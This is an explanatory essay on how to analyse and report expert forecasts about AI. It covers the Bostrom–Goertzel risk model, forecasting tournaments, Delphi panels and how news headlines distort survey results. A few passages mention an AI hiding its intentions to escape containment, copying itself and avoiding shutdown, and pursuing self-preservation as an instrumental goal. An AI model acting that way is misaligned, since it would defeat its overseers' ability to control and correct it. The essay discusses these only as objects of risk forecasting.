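The dispute about whether humans can give an AI safe goals matters most to the gap between the two men's final estimates. If they agreed about it, their estimates would differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with 4.3 if they agreed about containment instead. On these numbers, research on teaching human values to AI would narrow their disagreement more than research on whether an AI could hide its intentions.

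The model also makes it possible to combine the two forecasts step by step instead of averaging only their final estimates. With equal weights at every step, the combined risk is 0.26, whereas the average of the final estimates is 0.31. Combining the steps separately allows for Bostrom being right about containment and Goertzel about goals, while averaging the final estimates means assuming that one of them is right about everything.

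Baum and colleagues also use the model to explain a policy dispute. Bostrom favors strict confinement, which cuts off the AI and even its developers from the outside world, while Goertzel thinks an AI is safer if it interacts with many people. Confinement makes a takeover less likely, but it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. If it lowers the probability at the containment step by 0.1 and raises the probability of unsafe goals from humans by 0.1, the risk falls from 0.51 to 0.48 with Bostrom's numbers but stays at 0.10 with Goertzel's.

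Baum and colleagues estimated the numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, mainly for illustration, and say some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also think that 0.25 is probably too high, since people may never build a self-improving AI, and that both experts could be mistaken. The model's structure is therefore more useful than its results. A survey could improve on the model by asking many experts for the probability at each step.

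### Whether discussion removes disagreement

In the XPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and rationales that improved other people's forecasts. These are unusually good conditions for changing minds. Yet *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and others, 2023), the main report on the tournament, describes large disagreements and minimal convergence.

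The two groups differed most on questions about AI. The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median date for a system that passes four set tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that the world economy grows over 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |

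Both groups thought AGI likely by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would come by mid-century and whether explosive growth would follow. At most 15 experts answered the questions about Bostrom, so the medians for those questions are rough.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design and carry out together. They spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading and talking online and by video call. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and others, summarises the institute's 2024 report on the project. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

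| Median | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

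(Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Severe harm means extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.)

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments made during the project. The last three rows are more informative than that change. The groups agreed that powerful AI is coming and gave fairly similar odds of severe harm in the long run, but their forecasts of when AI would take over from humans differed by four centuries.

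Participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced none. But one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability were weak cruxes. A survey limited to these topics would probably miss the reasons for disagreement about catastrophe.

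The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The institute thinks misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

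The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so less committed experts might change their views more. But evidence from other fields suggests that a full change of mind is uncommon. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, and 24% reported no change. About 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a little.

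### Learning, conformity and drop-out in Delphi rounds

Delphi panels, by contrast, often converge. The experts may have learned from one another, or they may have moved towards the majority without being persuaded. The spread of answers can also shrink because dissenters stop responding. Speed and Metwally warn that the search for consensus can sideline minority views, and cite drop-out rates above 90% in some Delphi studies.

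On the invented panel, any of these could make it look as though the experts were coming to agree.

| What happened between rounds | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|
| (First round) | 23.3 years | 2043.5 |
| Learning: the academics who said 2060, 2065, 2075 and 2100 find out that robots don't count and now say 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2055 | 12.0 years | 2036 |
| Conformity: every expert moves halfway to the median | 11.7 years | 2043.5 |
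| Drop-out: the experts who said 2075 and 2100 leave | 15.7 years | 2031.5 |

Standard deviations alone can't show whether the spread narrowed between rounds because experts changed their minds or because some dropped out, but the individual answers can. To check whether drop-out is the cause, the analyst should recalculate the first-round spread using only the people who also answered the second round. If that spread is already as small as the second round's, the narrowing came from drop-out rather than changed minds. The analyst should also compare the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed.

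When experts revise their forecasts after seeing the panel's answers, it can be hard to tell whether they have learned something or are conforming. Experts who conform move towards the median from both sides, and those furthest away often move most. Experts who have learned something may all move in the same direction, even away from the median, and can usually name the argument or fact that persuaded them. Careless first answers also tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, so it helps to have some experts answer twice without seeing any feedback. Half of the rest could see only the panel's numbers, and the other half only its reasons. If experts who see only the numbers revise as much as those who see only the reasons, conformity is the more likely explanation. Researchers can also check whether the revisions made forecasts more accurate on questions that have since resolved.

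Drop-out matters even in small studies. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to a Delphi study on research priorities. Fifteen took part and 12 completed the second round. The 272-expert Delphi study lost about the same share of its panel over three rounds. In Ojanen and colleagues' study of European AI governance, 12 of the 22 first-round respondents returned and seven new people joined. The researchers saw no systematic difference between returning and new respondents, but that doesn't show whether the ten who left held different views.

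### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field found that respondents who knew less about AI safety research were less worried about catastrophe, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

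The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5% of the variance. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

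The selection of respondents could explain much of the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that risks are overstated. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they also rated their familiarity about two points higher than the others did, they alone could produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among everyone else. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would test this.

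The response rate was only about 10%, and people who know the safety literature and reject it may have had little interest in answering. Worry about AI may also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than result from reading about them.

Field also had respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Their ratings changed little, and the changes didn't differ significantly between the texts. A few minutes of reading may be too little, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for their view. Unfamiliarity may still explain why some of Field's respondents have no firm opinion.

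### Separating forecasts from wishes and values

Ojanen and colleagues asked experts to rate probability and desirability separately. They found that 86% of experts wanted robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only about a quarter thought it likely. Asked about the statement that AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up, 81% called it likely and 86% called it undesirable.

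Averages for the whole panel can't test for desirability bias, the tendency to think an event more likely because one wants it. The experts doubted that they would get what they wanted, but those who wanted an event more could still have thought it more likely than the others did. Suppose six experts rate the desirability of a global treaty at 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and its probability, in the same order, at 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. On average, they find it desirable (4.3) and unlikely (2.0), but the experts who want it more also tend to think it more likely, with a correlation of 0.82.

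The analyst should therefore calculate the correlation between what experts want and what they believe separately for each statement. A strong positive correlation suggests wishful thinking, and a strong negative one suggests that people overrate what they fear. Neither is proof, because experts may prefer a policy because they think it can work. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Their wishes may have shaped this belief, but believing that people can control AGI is also a sensible reason to want it.

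Researchers can separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking experts which policies they would support if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and which if it were 20%. If experts who disagree about policy choose the same policies at each level, their dispute is about the probability. If they still choose differently, they disagree about values or about whether the policies would work, and researchers can ask a follow-up question to find out which.

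Few Delphi studies allow such comparisons for AI policy. Ojanen and colleagues note that most Delphi studies on AI concern its use in fields such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. A 2023 Delphi study on AI ethics by Stahl and others allows a partial comparison. Formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least popular measures in that study, whereas Ojanen and colleagues' panel strongly supported both regulation and citizen participation, but put participation last when it had to rank priorities.

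Experts who give similar ratings can also disagree about priorities. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, experts gave similar ratings for how serious the risks from AI are, but their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harms to society and others of a long-term threat to human survival. They also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced systems.

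## Writing up the result and reading one written by others

Most readers will see very little of what an analyst learned about a panel, perhaps only one sentence a journalist picks out. A report should therefore state the disagreement prominently near the top and give enough detail below for others to check it.

Fields that have used expert elicitation for longer already expect this. Under *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, assessors define the question precisely, choose suitable experts and record their reasons. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* calls for explicit judgements and transparent use of them, so that decisions remain accountable. For a survey on AI, the report should show, in this order:

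1. The exact question, with its definitions, instructions and answer form. A paraphrase such as "human-level AI" isn't enough.
2. Who answered and who did not. This means the numbers of people who received an invitation, replied, answered this particular question and left between rounds, for each group.
3. Every answer in a plot, with a separate plot for each version of the question.
4. The median, the quartiles and the deciles, which cut off the lowest and highest tenths of answers. When LEAP's experts gave the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the quartiles were 30% and 81%, but the deciles were 10% and 95%.
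5. The share of people who answered "never", "already" or "don't know". In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know".
6. Camps and group differences, if the analysis found any, with the number of people in each camp.
7. The main reasons on each side, and how many people gave them.
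8. The data, without names, and a list of every answer that the analyst corrected or left out.

A report should include forecasters' reasons even when their forecasts agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters mostly expected similar levels of progress but gave very different written reasons. Some attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff. Experts can also agree on why they are uncertain. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists, all of whom ranked the effect of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures.

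### Quartiles are not a confidence interval

The comparison panel's quartiles are 2040.5 and 2047, so half of the experts' even-chance dates lie between them. A journalist could easily misreport this as a 50% chance of advanced AI arriving in that period, but each expert also thinks that AI could arrive much earlier or later. If each had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years, averaging their probabilities would give only about a one-in-eight chance of arrival in that period.

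A caption can prevent the mistake: "Half of the experts' dates fall between these years. Each expert also considers earlier and later dates possible." If the experts gave ranges, the report can add a typical one. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the value per employee of top AI companies in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and a 25% chance to $21 million or more.

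### A headline and its replacement

A newspaper could sum up the invented panel as "Experts expect advanced AI in 2043". Suppose that the researchers invited 20 people, that nobody answered "never", and that most of the written reasons were about present methods or chips. The report could then offer this paragraph instead:

> Experts on this panel disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Of the 20 people invited, 12 named the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. Six named years from 2028 to 2032, and six named years from 2055 to 2100. Nobody answered "never". The median, 2043.5, falls between the two groups and matches nobody's forecast. The quartiles are 2030 and 2062.5. Four of the six laboratory staff and two of the six academics gave early dates. Most of the early group expect present methods to keep improving, while most of the late group expect a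 shortage of chips or think AI needs new methods. The panel is too small to show how common either view is among experts. The appendix contains the full question and all 12 answers.

An editor with space for one line could print "AI experts split between 2032 or sooner and 2055 or later". Like the original headline, this leaves out the 50% chance, but it no longer gives a date that nobody chose.

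The comparison panel needs much less description. "Ten of 12 experts gave dates between 2038 and 2050, with a median of 2043.5" is a fair summary, and dividing the panel into early and late camps would mislead readers.

### The case for showing experts separately

The model paragraph gives a median, followed by a warning about it, but some specialists would rather not combine the answers at all. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) discusses when it is sensible to ask experts for probabilities. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides for a talk based partly on that paper, Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of experts' judgements than to combine them. He argues that if experts have very different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anybody's judgement.

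For example, in 1995 he and David Keith published climate experts' forecasts as a row of box plots, one for each expert. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (CCSP, 2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, reprints two of these charts. All but one of the experts largely agreed about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They differed much more about the temperature gap between the poles and the equator, although the two quantities are closely related. Pooling the warming forecasts into a single curve would have hidden the one expert's dissent in a slightly wider spread. In a later study of forests, experts sometimes disagreed about whether climate change would raise or lower the amount of carbon stored. Averaging a large gain and a large loss could give a figure near zero, which readers would take to mean "no effect".

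The draft recommends working out what each expert's view would mean for a decision, and cites *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (Keith, 1996) in support. Policymakers can then see whether the disagreement matters to them. (Morgan and Keith both worked on the CCSP report, so it isn't independent support for their position.)

Suppose the labour ministry's retraining scheme will be ready in 2040, and 100,000 workers will go without help for each year that AI arrives before then. If the ministry plans with the invented panel's median of 2043.5, it expects nobody to go without help. If it instead calculates the number for each expert's date, treating that date as certain, the six early dates leave between 800,000 and 1.2 million workers without help and the six late dates leave none. The average over all 12 is 500,000.

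Morgan says analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions for use in a nonlinear model, meaning one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its input. The retraining example is nonlinear because dates after 2040 all give the same result. But averaging the experts' probabilities rather than their dates would also give an expected 500,000 workers, so his rule is stricter than this case requires. The rule matters more when a model has several inputs. An expert who expects AI early may also expect employers to adopt it quickly, and an analyst who pools the two inputs separately would pair one expert's date with another's speed of adoption.

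### What a consensus statement can leave out

Disagreement can also disappear when experts have to agree on a text, as they do for reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers also need to know about extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or play down.

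The main example in the long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* is the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers, which projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow much faster, because the models could not represent it. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise sea level by about five metres. The previous report's summary had given a figure for that ice sheet's possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention it. The upper limit for this century was also lower than before, so the risk appeared to have shrunk. The full chapters did explain the limitations.

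*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter responding to the article, called several of its statements misleading, including the suggestion that seeking consensus too early had led the IPCC to understate the risk. *Scientific consensus-seeking* describes a different criticism, from political philosophers, that such assessments hide legitimate disagreement.

Individual interviews can help check whether an agreed text understates experts' uncertainty. CCSP compared the IPCC's 90% range for the effect of airborne particles on the climate with the ranges given by 24 leading experts. Thirteen gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven gave an upper limit above the IPCC's. Many of the experts were therefore less certain than the agreed range implied, though the comparison doesn't show that they were right. Organisers of a Delphi study on AI could make the same comparison by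 collecting each expert's range privately before the panel discusses a joint statement.

### The case for one figure

Combined forecasts are often more accurate than most of the individual ones. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If t is the true date, m the mean of the experts' dates and xᵢ the date of one expert, then:

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − variance of the experts' dates

The squared error of the mean is therefore never larger than the experts' average squared error, and the gap grows as the experts disagree more. If advanced AI arrived in 2045, the invented panel's mean of 2049.6 would be less than five years off, while every expert would be at least ten years off. But if it arrived in 2031, the mean would be almost 19 years off, while the six early experts would all be within three years. Averaging works best when individual errors fall on both sides of the truth, and badly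 when only one camp has understood the problem.

The studies that Cooke and colleagues collected support combining experts' judgments. Most individual experts failed a test of statistical accuracy, but equal-weight combinations of their distributions scored 0.54 on average in a similar test, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. The comparison is rough because the combinations were tested on fewer questions at a time, which makes the test easier to pass. For single-number predictions, averaging everyone's best guess typically produced 1.65 times the error of a combination weighted by past performance.

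Many decisions also need a single number. A ministry dividing a budget between AI, pandemics and floods can't easily use 12 separate charts. If the report doesn't combine the forecasts, readers will probably do so themselves, most likely by averaging the best guesses, which was the least accurate method in that study.

Combining experts' forecasts doesn't imply that the experts agree. Cooke (2007), who has spent decades developing ways to combine judgements, says experts come to agree through the scientific method itself, so a structured survey cannot aim for agreement.

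Too much emphasis on dissent can also mislead readers. If a journalist had quoted the one dissenting expert on climate sensitivity beside one of the others, readers might have assumed that the field was evenly divided. In the Cybernews poll, nearly six times as many researchers said AGI already exists as said it can never exist, yet an article could give both sides equal space. Reports can prevent this by stating how many experts hold each view whenever they describe it.

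A combined figure summarizes the comparison panel well, but a report on the invented panel should first give the counts for the two camps. If a decision still requires one number, the analyst should calculate it from the experts' full distributions, name the rule used to combine them, and print the result beside those counts.

### How readers interpret what they are given

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probabilities they gave for "likely" differed by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' probabilities for "not likely" overlapped with others' for "likely". If even a small group of senior scientists differs this much, a newspaper's readers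 can't know what probability "likely" means in "most experts think AGI is likely by 2050".

Printing numbers may create another problem. According to the extracts in Grist, Oppenheimer and colleagues thought policymakers and scientists inevitably anchor on whatever figures a summary contains. That is plausible, but they don't test it. The exercise with the committee doesn't test it either, because its members interpreted isolated words rather than reading a report on a divided panel.

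Researchers could compare the formats by randomly giving readers the one-line headline, the median with its quartiles, or the model paragraph, then asking how many of the 12 experts named a date before 2040. The correct answer for the invented panel is six. They would also ask how much readers trust the experts and when the ministry should start its scheme, because readers who learn that the experts disagree might dismiss them altogether. Other readers should get the comparison panel in the same formats. If they also concluded that the experts were split, the format would be giving a false impression of division.

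### From a questionnaire to a headline

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 shows how a survey result can change before it reaches the public. The table traces the result through to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| Stage | Main content | What the reader could no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| A panelist's answer | The predicted share of the panel's votes for each scenario | How likely the panelist thought each scenario was |
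| The institute's original report | Average "probabilities" of 23% for rapid and 28% for slow progress | That these were vote shares, and how far panelists differed |
| Gizmodo's article | A 23% chance that the technology leaders' timeline comes true | The figure for slow progress, and the moderate scenario |
| Gizmodo's headline | The average expert disagrees | The 23% |

The most serious error came from the institute, which later corrected its wording, so Gizmodo can't be blamed for calling the figure a chance. But the article also treated the rapid scenario as much the same thing as superintelligence and counted the superforecasters, a separate group, among the experts. Both panelists it quoted doubted that change would be so fast, and it quoted nobody who expected rapid progress. The headline is defensible because an average of 23% is far below the company leaders' confidence, but a reader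 would not guess from it that some of the panel may agree with those leaders.

A summary by the survey's own organisers can also lose important details. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares the institute's blog post with its full report. The post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group and added that people debated the significance of the milestone. The report explained that they did so because the test compares AI with a fixed human score from 2024, many of its questions reward access to data, and developers can enter many systems. One respondent wrote that with enough attempts, one of them would eventually pass by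 chance. Some of those who gave early dates were therefore saying that the test was easy to beat, which is different from saying that AI will soon forecast better than they do.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down an AI victory. It also quotes a superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, so the group did not all agree. But anyone can compare the two texts Good Judgment quotes, and the blog post did leave out the reasons.

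Even writers who value disagreement can fail to report it. Sarma and colleagues write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", yet their summary of the AI Impacts survey gives only the median dates, not the quartiles. They mention only in a footnote that the wording of a question can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

Someone who reads "23%" in a news report should first find out what the figure measures. It could be a share of experts, an average probability or, as here, a predicted share of votes. The original report should contain the wording of the question and the spread of the answers. If it doesn't, readers can't tell from the figure whether experts agree.

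### Forecasts that have come due

On LEAP's programming question, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 would be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the final result for 2026 can't now be lower than that.

The institute's summary doesn't give the quartiles of the experts' forecasts for 2026, which would affect how to interpret this result. If the upper quartile was 35%, at least a quarter of the experts expected a score higher than 33%, and the result was well within the range of expert opinion. If it was 20%, at least three-quarters of the experts forecast too low a score, and the group had misjudged the speed of progress. A reader who knows only the median can't tell which is true. The high forecasts for 2030 from the top quarter of superforecasters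 suggested that some panelists expected fast progress, but not that it would come within weeks.

The size of the surprise is also uncertain, because GPT-5.2 reached its score by solving only five of 15 problems. According to a reader of the institute's post, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Five is a large improvement for one model but only two more than the earlier models' combined total. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more likely when several companies' models take the test.

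Older forecasts were further off. Gizmodo reports that in 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These cases make the cautious forecasters look worse than they may turn out to be. Early progress can show that a forecast was too slow before its date arrives, but nobody can know that a forecast was too fast until its date has passed. If programming scores had stalled in early 2026, nobody could yet have said that the experts' forecast for the year was too high. A fair count should include only questions whose dates have all passed, whatever the outcome.

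Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results on AI benchmarks. The median forecast was basically right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, so anyone who expected much faster progress on those two was wrong. It was fairly close on tests of using a computer (OSWorld) and fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified), although Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median was far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it was 20 percentage points too low. The author guessed from the respondents' written reasons that some had thought of the test as hard and not extended the existing trend.

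The sceptics were right about at least one prominent forecast, Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, which beat the LEAP panel's forecast that winter, still failed 10 of the 15 programming problems.
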